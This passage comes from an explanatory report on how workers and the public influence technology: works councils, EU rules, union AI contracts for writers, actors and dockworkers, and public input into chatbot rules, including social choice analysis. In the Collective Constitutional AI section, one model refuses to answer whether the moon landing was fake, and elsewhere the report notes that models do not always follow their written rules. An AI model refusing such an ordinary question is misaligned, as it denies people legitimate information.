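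In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-invented the programming language Simula. Nygaard and his colleagues had planned to study factory computer systems and write reports for the union, but they soon decided that reports would change little. They chose to count only action by the union as a result of the project. Local union groups then used textbooks written for them to investigate the planning and control systems that managers were buying for their factories.

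This led to "data agreements", first at single companies and then, in 1975, between Norway's main union and employers' confederations. Employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in language non-specialists could understand. Workers could elect a data steward, a colleague with the time and training to examine the systems. Elmqvist and colleagues cite Nygaard's own account that workers resisted change less because they had influence over it, though he was not neutral.

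Similar projects in Sweden and Denmark showed a limit of these agreements. A union could object to a system, but the employer was choosing among products that vendors had already designed with managers in mind. If none of those products supported skilled work, the union had no better product to request.

In the early 1980s, newspapers were replacing metal type with computers, and typographers, who arranged the text and pictures on each page, expected to lose that work to editors at terminals. The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, tried to create an alternative. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with Swedish and Danish researchers to design computer tools for typographers.

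Written specifications failed at first because the typographers could not picture the system from them. The researchers then built mock-ups from paper, plywood and projected slides, with a cardboard box standing in for a laser printer. The typographers pretended to lay out pages on the mock-ups and pointed out what was missing. They wanted to see the page as it would look in print, move its parts around directly and enlarge details, while still making the decisions about layout and legibility themselves. Skilled workers would have stayed in charge of each new piece of work, as with record-playback machine tools.

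Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher, used these requirements in a system that the newspaper Aftonbladet tried out, but the system was not a commercial success. Typographers and journalists belonged to different unions and disagreed about who should lay out pages, so giving workers a say did not settle whose jobs the tool would protect. From 1985, cheap desktop-publishing software also let almost anyone with a personal computer lay out a page.

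UTOPIA needed a strong union, public research money and a vendor willing to build what the union wanted, and few places had all of these. Over time, most employers turned to standard software from large suppliers, which left less for their staff to design. The methods of participatory design spread much further than its political aims. Software companies now routinely test mock-ups on users, but the companies choose the users and decide what to do with their comments. The STEPS Centre, a research group in Sussex, quotes the researcher Adrian Smith's complaint that participatory design spread in forms "appropriated to the needs of capital".

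It is even harder for people to help choose the training signal for an AI model. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community can take part in training a model that costs more than a billion dollars, and focus on systems that people build on top of such models. They cite a review by Delgado and colleagues which found that, even there, most participation came after developers had made the main design decisions.

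### What a German works council can block

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Employees in Germany can elect one at any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, but those that do are mostly large and employ roughly two-fifths of private-sector workers. The Works Constitution Act gives councils a legal right to share in certain decisions, called co-determination, and weaker rights over others.

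| Subject | What the council can do | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can monitor staff | Withhold consent | Conciliation committee |
| Guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals, including any that AI draws up | Withhold consent | Conciliation committee |
| New equipment and working methods, including AI | Be informed and consulted | Employer |
| Dismissal of one employee | Be heard first, and object | Employer, then a labour court if the employee sues |
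| Major reorganisation | Negotiate over the change and over compensation | Employer on the change, conciliation committee on compensation |
| Products and investment | Make proposals | Employer, who must give reasons for refusing |

The first right is the most important for AI. The Act covers technical devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance, but since the 1970s Germany's Federal Labour Court has applied it to any device capable of doing so, whatever the employer intends. That includes almost any program that records who did what and when. An employer who installs one without the works council's consent risks a court order to stop using it. If talks fail, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

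Councils often use this right to bargain over conditions. A council might accept a warehouse scanner provided that managers see only team averages and never use the data to discipline anyone. Deutsche Telekom's group-wide council has signed several agreements with management on digital technology since 2016. Haipeter et al. (2024) describe the results, including a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and a more flexible kind of agreement for IT systems. Flexibility matters because a traditional agreement describes the program as it was when both sides signed, and a model can change with every update.

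The right also has gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring that the works council could object to, even though ChatGPT might change the work a great deal.

Council members are rarely experts in software. They can call in an outside adviser at the employer's expense, but normally have to show that they need one. A 2021 amendment removed that requirement for councils that have to assess AI, though the council and the employer must still agree on the adviser and the fee. An adviser can help the council understand what a program maximises, but doesn't give the council any more power to change it.

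If Amazon's automation plan came to a German warehouse with a works council, the council could block software that measured each picker's rate until it got acceptable terms, and it could demand compensation for people who lost their jobs. But it could not stop the company from buying robots so that it needed fewer pickers. In Bovens's terms, the council is a forum that has power over surveillance but can only ask questions about the aim of reducing paid hours.

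Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council can also propose alternatives to the company's production and investment programme in order to protect jobs, as Lucas's shop stewards did in the Lucas Plan. The employer must discuss the proposal but can refuse it. In a workplace with more than 100 employees, the employer must explain any refusal in writing.

A veto over monitoring may also not protect workers from losing control in other ways. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examined a case in which managers were not trying to build a surveillance system, but the software still centralised knowledge about the work and left workers with less power. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German unions, proposes that councils get involved earlier, through a moderated discussion of a system's specification. It separates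 technology that assists a worker from technology to which the employer delegates the task, which is roughly the distinction between augmentation and automation.

Employees in German companies have some influence over larger decisions through the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. They elect half of its members in companies with more than 2,000 employees, and a third in most others with more than 500. But where employees elect half the board, shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote if there is a tie.

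### Evidence on consultation, investment and automation

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD study, Milanez (2025) ran an experiment on consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulation of an algorithmic management system, software that does some of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks. Researchers varied its design in ways meant to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed which design the firm should use. They agreed on one that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the work better.

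*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the experiment as finding that consultation preserved the gains, but Milanez concluded only that participants believed it would. A simulation also cannot show whether managers would keep to the agreed design in a bad year, when a faster pace would save money.

The selection of firms further limits what the result can show. A firm whose managers and works council barely speak to each other is unlikely to invite researchers in to watch them negotiate, and firms without a council could not have taken part in the same way. Even if Milanez had picked three firms at random and all three had succeeded, the result would be weak evidence about other firms, because this would still happen about one time in 20 if consultation worked in only 37 percent of firms. The experiment shows that such agreements are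 possible, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries to find out how common they are.

Larger surveys avoid the problem of small samples but not selection bias. OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, published in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found that workers reported better outcomes from AI where employers had consulted or trained them. Employers who consult or train workers may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain the result.

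Better evidence exists on whether giving workers power discourages investment. The economic argument is that owners will hesitate to buy expensive machines if workers can demand a share of the returns afterwards. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this with a 1994 German reform. Smaller stock corporations founded before August of that year had to keep giving a third of their supervisory board seats to employees, while newer ones did not. The two groups differed mainly in when they were founded, so the comparison does not depend on which firms wanted employee directors. Wages were about the same in both, and companies with employee directors invested, if anything, more. But employees with a third of the seats can always be outvoted, so the study offers little evidence about what would happen if they could block a decision.

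Findings on works councils and technology are mixed. Using German data from 2016, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that workplaces with councils had less digital technology on average, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding jobs. Among more than 21,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use digital monitoring than those without. Staff may accept monitoring more readily when someone can limit what managers do with the data.

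None of this shows that co-determination steers companies towards augmentation. In a German survey on AI, about two-thirds of companies saw no effect on employment and a third saw a slight fall. Managers and works councils largely agreed about that, but councils expected employees to lose some freedom to make decisions, while managers expected hardly any change.

### European Union law and the Quality Jobs Act

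EU law protects some workers from automated management systems, but gives them little say over what those systems are for. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, covers people who find work through apps, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists their new rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers' representatives can also bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for, much as in Germany.

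The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well. It bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies as high-risk those systems that help to hire, dismiss or monitor people or assign them tasks. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system and must have a competent person oversee it. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't require employers to get anyone's agreement, although member states may pass stronger laws.

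The AI Act may also miss much of the software used to manage people. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports an OECD survey in which 67 percent of US firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4 percent in Europe. Most of these tools were not AI. A program that counts scans and flags the slowest five percent of workers needs only simple arithmetic, so it could fall outside the Act even if it affects workers in the same way as a system the Act covers.

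EU data-protection law applies to personal data whether or not a program uses AI. But Aloisi and De Stefano note that an employer can comply with the law and still impose unreasonable targets. They want unions to bargain over a system's introduction and design, because workers who hear about a system only shortly before it is installed have no real influence. In an EU survey cited by Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish report, 62 percent of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage work, but only 18 percent had received a detailed explanation.

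The Commission's proposed remedy is the Quality Jobs Act. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission planned to adopt the proposal on 15 December, according to Stanciuc's *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (2026). Leaked drafts would stop employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' mental abilities, though governments could allow exceptions such as checking for fatigue in dangerous jobs. Member states would have to keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) adds that a draft would ban dismissal by algorithm and let unions request a review of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. The text could still change before adoption, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to approve it.

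A review of flawed systems would help workers if a program miscounted their idle time, but probably less if the program worked as intended and the target was the problem.

Employers object that each new right adds cost and delay. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök, an adviser at the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, writes that the confederation wants the Act to focus on simplification and competitiveness and to respect national labour models. Swedish unions and employers settle many of these questions by collective agreement, so an EU rule could displace arrangements that both sides prefer. German employers' associations have long wanted to limit the works council's veto to software meant for monitoring, because under the courts' reading of the law, employers can have to negotiate over a routine office program.

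Consulting staff can be expensive if it delays a new program. If a scheduling program would save a company €20,000 a month, six months of talks cost it €120,000. If the talks then raise savings by a tenth, by improving the program or making staff more willing to use it, the company would need five years to recover the money, and it may have replaced the software by then. The case for consultation is stronger if staff would otherwise have worked around the program, or if the calculation includes the benefit to staff as well as the company's saving. The case is weaker for a small firm, which may pay about as much for legal advice as a large one and has fewer paid hours to save.

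## Union contracts that limit replacement: screenwriters, actors and dockworkers

Unlike German works councils, three American unions have won some power over whether employers may replace people with machines. Hollywood's screenwriters and actors struck for months in 2023, partly over AI, and dockworkers closed container ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Their current contracts all run until 2030.

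### Screenwriters

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended its strike with an agreement that AI is not a writer and that nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers. According to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to work on must treat that person as the first writer and cannot pay only a rewrite fee. For example, if an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, the rule prevents a studio from saving $60,000 in fees by generating a poor first draft and hiring someone to fix it.

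Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios may not require them to. Studios must tell writers when material they hand over, including notes on a script, contains AI-generated text, according to WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*. The agreement left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, though the guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

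The 2026 contract keeps these terms and adds a duty to give notice. A studio must tell the guild if it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a publicly available AI system on scripts (WGA, 2026). If the guild asks, the studio must discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The studio does not have to pay writers or get their consent, and the duty does not cover a studio that trains a model for its own use.

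The WGA's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which was short of money because medical costs had risen sharply and the industry had fewer jobs. The guild expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million more. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted a four-year term, instead of the usual three, to get the increases. Writers will therefore wait a year longer than usual to renegotiate their AI terms, while the technology keeps improving.

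### Actors

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and pay for replicas in 2023. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes what changed three years later:

| Use | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica the producer did not make, such as one the actor already had | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus repeat payments where a live performance would earn them |
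| Replica that dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Licence to train a public AI system on performances | No specific duty to give notice | Notice to the union, and discussion if it asks |

Requiring consent protects actors whom producers want to copy, but not those who lose parts to invented people, which the contract calls "Synthetics". Since 2023, producers have had to notify the union and bargain before using one. They now also state that they do not intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a replica of a real actor. The summary does not define that value, so the two sides could disagree about whether a lower cost counts.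 RedShark News reported that union leaders expect the clause to limit Synthetics to a few unusual cases.

If a producer breaks these promises, an arbitrator may award more than the wage a human would have earned. If the award were limited to that wage, a producer would lose nothing by breaking its promises, even if the union caught every violation.

In advertising, SAG-AFTRA has tried to remove the saving from using a replica instead of the performer. Under its 2025 commercials contract, using a replica requires consent and costs 1.5 times the fee for a recording session, plus the usual payments for showing the advertisement, according to the union. If the session fee is $1,000, a replica costs $1,500, so it saves money only if it cuts other costs, such as travel and studio time, by more than $500. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes a similar charge for adding a synthetic performer to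 a commercial that also features a human one.

### Dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) strike in 2024 was its first along the whole coast since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Members went back to work that October with a promised 62 percent pay rise but no agreement on automation, and talks on automation broke down in November. The union and port employers settled in January 2025, days before another strike deadline. The contract covers about 24,000 workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

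The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' alliance, prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. The dockworkers' union had won a similar ban on full automation in 2018.

Employers may partially automate, but they must notify the union before buying the equipment. The notice must explain how the equipment will affect safety and productivity, how many people will run it, and what new work it will create for each trade. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. The process can take seven months or more. The union can delay a machine and bargain over its staffing, but cannot block it permanently.

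Once the technology is running, the union can demand an outside audit to check that it works as the employer said it would. A terminal operator that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for workers. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The contract ties jobs to machines most directly in its rules for new yard cranes, which stack containers on land. Workers may operate these cranes remotely, but each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. The operator must also control the crane's vertical and horizontal movements, with help from cameras, sensors and devices that stop the load from swinging. The contract therefore requires the crane to be designed to assist its operator. Cranes already in use keep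 their current staffing. Labor Notes reports that employers at one New Jersey terminal can assign a worker several cranes at a time over a video feed.

### Evidence on automated ports

There is little evidence that automation makes ports more productive, although employers say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). For *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed port officials, terminal operators, unions and equipment makers. The interviewees agreed that automation can make work safer by keeping people away from machines. Some operators said automated equipment stacked containers more densely, while others said it moved them more slowly. GAO found too little research to draw broad conclusions, and no usable data on automation's effects.

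Studies of two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach differ on how automation affected jobs. A study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union concluded that automation had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. A study co-written by Michael Nacht found that paid hours rose 31.5 percent at the automated terminals and 13.9 percent at the other terminals, AJOT reported.

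Both could be right. If cargo at the automated terminals grew by 50 percent while paid hours grew by 31.5 percent, each container would need about 12 percent less labour. The automated terminals may also have taken business from neighbouring terminals. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that growth or decline in trade can outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

Simpler software may be the better investment. Port officials and operators told the auditors they saw more promise in automating processes than equipment, according to S&P Global. One example of process automation is a system that shares information between terminals and truckers.

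### One task under four rules

These contracts use four mechanisms: a ban, a worker's right to choose, a fee and a guarantee of jobs. A hypothetical terminal shows how each would affect what an employer buys. The terminal has to stack 60 containers an hour, and an operator costs $60 an hour.

| Crane | Operators needed | Equipment cost per container | Labour cost per container | Total | Total with one operator per crane |
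|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Assisted, a third faster | 3 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Remote, four cranes per operator | 1 | $3.50 | $1.00 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Fully automatic | 0 | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |

With no contract, the terminal buys the automatic cranes. If a contract bans full automation, the remote cranes are the cheapest option left, and they save only one of the four jobs. Crane makers would then compete to increase the number of machines each operator can run.

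If crane operators could refuse new equipment, as writers can refuse to use AI, manufacturers would have a reason to build cranes that operators liked. But a terminal needs only one operator willing to run four remote cranes, and the other three operators could still lose their jobs. Writers face the same problem if studios prefer to hire those who choose to work faster with AI.

A fee on each container moved by a remote or automatic crane would have to exceed $1.50 to make the assisted crane the cheapest option. With a smaller fee, the terminal would still buy automatic cranes, but the workers would get some of the savings. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a similar charge on containers to compensate dockworkers for lost work. Containers became standard anyway, and the companies still pay the charge.

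When each crane must have its own operator, the assisted crane is the cheapest option, because the terminal can no longer save money by assigning one person to several machines. The terminal still needs only three operators where it once needed four, unless it handles a third more cargo, so the guarantee protects the number of jobs per machine but not the total. Screenwriters also have a staffing guarantee, which requires many series to employ at least two writers besides the head writer during production. The 2026 contract extends this rule to more streaming series.

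### Consumers and newcomers

Critics object that such contracts protect existing members at everyone else's expense. In the example, the assisted crane costs $1.50 more per container than the automatic one. For a container of 5,000 shirts, that adds 0.03 cents per shirt, but over ten million containers it adds up to $15 million.

Delays could cost consumers much more. In *Now Comes the Hard Part of the Dockworkers Fight*, the shipping analyst Tirschwell (2024) argues that the United States builds new terminals so slowly that it can add capacity only by moving more cargo through existing ones, and that work rules prevent this. His argument is strongest where a rule blocks a machine that would clearly move more containers. But the contract explicitly allows terminals to add yard cranes and stack containers more densely, and evidence on whether full automation is faster is mixed.

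The dockworkers' contract pays newcomers less. Since October 2026, new workers have started at $30 an hour, while those with at least four qualifying years earn the top rate of $54. By the contract's last year, the top rate will be $63 and the starting rate will still be $30. A year qualifies only if the worker gets at least 800 hours of work.

The unions' limits on replacement protect jobs better than severance pay does. Severance pay helps only people who already have a job, but a rule that every new crane needs an operator also creates a post for someone not yet hired. A staffing rule is one of the few protections for people whom a company like Amazon would otherwise never hire. The actors' limits on Synthetics could similarly help a performer who has yet to get a first part.

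### The power to stop production

Dockworkers can bargain over machines partly because stopping work at a port is expensive for others. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2 percent of the ports' workers, were negotiating a new contract. Employers estimated that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reported that the two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November.

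A customer-service agent has much less power if software can answer the calls during a strike. Automation can also weaken a union that is strong today, and Labor Notes says port employers want it partly to make strikes less effective. The actors' ban on using replicas during a strike is valuable because it protects their ability to bargain for everything else.

Unions reply that workers with weak bargaining power need more of it. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from the pro-union Economic Policy Institute, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. The writers' guild also has AI protections in several contracts with online media companies, where a strike would do far less damage than one at a port. Still, few workers can bargain for such protections,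 since only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union.

### What US law makes employers bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer whose workers have a union to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer must also provide information the union needs for bargaining, but it does not have to agree to anything. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer, unless an existing contract forbids the change.

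The law is less clear about decisions to buy labour-saving technology. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled in *Fibreboard* that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that investment in labour-saving machinery lay at "the core of entrepreneurial control" and did not require bargaining. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the effects on workers but not over the decision itself.

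Neither case was about automation, so how they apply to it depends largely on the facts. An employer that replaces people with software can expect to bargain over severance, retraining and transfers, but may not have to bargain over whether to buy the software. The rules on surveillance are stronger, as they are in Germany. The National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace.

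Unions can still negotiate for more than the law guarantees. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld International Longshoremen's Association rules that reserved some container-packing work near ports for dockworkers. The Court found that the rules were a lawful way to preserve members' work.

The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would penalise employers for breaking labour law, stop them from permanently replacing strikers and help new unions get a first contract. The House passed versions in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. The act would give more workers the power to demand terms like the dockworkers', but it would not specifically require employers to bargain before buying AI.

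A law could make labour-saving technology a mandatory subject of bargaining and require notice before purchase, as the ILA contract does. Its drafters would have to decide which software updates counted. A seven-month process is manageable for a crane that will last for decades, but an AI developer may release several new models in those seven months.

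## Public input into how chatbots behave

Most people affected by a chatbot have no union that could bargain with its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give outsiders a say in another way, by asking samples of the public how a chatbot should behave and using some of the answers in written rules for training it.

### How written rules steer training

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method starts from a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model writes two answers to the same request, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes similar answers more likely. User ratings can steer a model in a similar way, but nobody can read the values behind those ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the unexplained choices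 of paid raters.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, combines hard limits, such as refusing to help build a bomb, with defaults that users can change, such as tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The company's models do not always follow the rules, because training can lag behind a new version of the rules or produce behavior that nobody intended.

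### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, trained a model on rules written by members of the public. They believe they were the first to do this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race using the company's data. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

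Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could propose one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B. To score each statement, the researchers multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

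score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 90 percent of each group supports scores 0.81. One supported by all of group A but only half of group B scores 0.5. If A is twice as large as B, 83 percent of all participants agree with that second statement, yet it gets a low score.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. The cut-off was 0.723, so no statement could pass unless at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the principle about respect quoted above.

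About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. They also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

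When people compared the two models, their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' scores on harm differed by 22 points, equivalent to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. But Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. They also did not directly measure how well either model followed its rules, or ask participants what should happen when two rules conflict.

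The public's model remained an experiment, though in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a new 79-page constitution that explains its reasoning. The law professor Gilad Abiri objects that it never mentions the experiment. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that if the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by half, they also differed by half, and that Anthropic ignored evidence that public input works.

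That overstates the conflict, because two lists can differ without contradicting each other, as when one has a rule about disability and the other leaves the subject out. Abiri is more convincing when he argues that publishing rules makes them transparent but does not make their authors answerable to the people the rules affect. The 1,002 participants had no way to make Anthropic explain which of their rules it left out of Claude's constitution, or why.

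### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI announced a grant programme in May 2023 and gave ten teams a total of $1 million to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In January 2024 it formed a Collective Alignment team to build on their work, according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI Establishes Collective Alignment Team to Harness Public Insights for AI Development*. The experiments never became binding, as the advocacy group One Project points out in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, but pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the rule changes OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

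For another study that year, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. Instead, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to it, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences and could have agreed with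 participants for that reason.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists the main outcomes:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Persuasive political writing for a broad audience | Clarified that the rules allow it, whatever the party or topic |
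| Political writing tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, pending work on safeguards |

OpenAI has a good reason for the refusal. It has to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million requests, while a person ranking four answers on a screen sees only one. But the company did not take the final proposals back to participants, who might have accepted that reason or suggested a compromise. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

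The range of answers on offer can also limit what people can express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of leading language models. If a model writes all four answers, every option may be far from what a participant wants.

OpenAI continued the work in January 2026 with a dataset called CoVal. Participants in the 2025 study had also rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and had written criteria of their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used about 15,000 of these criteria to score chatbot answers. A criterion's weight rises with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as one with the same average rating from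 a single person.

They then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. CoVal shows people's reasons as well as their rankings, but it is a research tool, and OpenAI did not promise to change any rule because of it.

### Why a vote may have no winner

These projects mostly looked for rules that nearly everyone could accept. Choosing between rival uses of AI is harder, even with a fair vote. Suppose a city asks residents whether AI should replace the staff who answer its phones (R), assist them (A), or be kept out of the job (K). The residents fall into three groups of equal size:

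| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | A | K |
| 2 | A | K | R |
| 3 | K | R | A |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer R to A, groups 1 and 2 prefer A to K, and groups 2 and 3 prefer K to R. So whichever option the city adopts, two-thirds of residents would prefer one of the others. Each group's preferences are coherent. Group 3, for example, might be phone staff who want no AI but would rather take redundancy pay than work at a pace that software sets.

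The city could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If it starts with R against A, R wins and then loses to K. Starting with A against K makes R the final winner, and starting with K against R makes A the final winner. An official who knew the residents' views could therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order.

This problem disappears if everyone places the options on one scale, from R through A to K, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Group 3 breaks this pattern because it ranks A, the middle option, last. If it ranked K first, A second and R third, A would beat R with the votes of groups 2 and 3, and K with the votes of groups 1 and 2.

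The same holds for any number of voters. If they line up by their favourite point on the scale, the middle voter's favourite can't lose to any other option. Against an option further towards K, for instance, the middle voter and everyone on the R side vote together, and they make up more than half. But people's views on AI at work may not fit one scale, since people who agree about cost can disagree about dignity or surveillance.

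The study of such problems is called social choice theory. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI and recommends methods based on the median for choosing numerical limits. In the customer-service example, suppose five parties want to allow at most 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30 percent of contacts to go unresolved. The median is 10 and the average is 13. If the party that wants 30 exaggerates and asks for 100, the average rises to 27, but the median stays at 10.

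Bachmann and colleagues also warn against relying on equal treatment alone. A system that ignores everyone treats everyone equally.

### Stages at which the public could decide

Bachmann and colleagues identify eight stages of building and running an AI system at which the people it affects could have a say. The questions below apply these stages to the customer-service example.

| Stage | A question the public could decide |
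|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Should AI answer these customers at all? |
| Collecting data | May the developer train on recorded calls? |
| Labelling data | Is a contact "resolved" if the customer gives up? |
| Choosing the type of model | Is a model that is easier to explain worth some loss of accuracy? |
| Setting the training objective | How much should a customer's loss count against the company's costs? |
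| Fine-tuning | Should the chatbot mention refunds without being asked? |
| Testing and approving release | How many unresolved contacts are too many? |
| Adjusting the system in use | Which documents should it consult before it answers? |

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public about fine-tuning. The developer or the company that bought the system still answered the other questions, including the one about the customer's $40.

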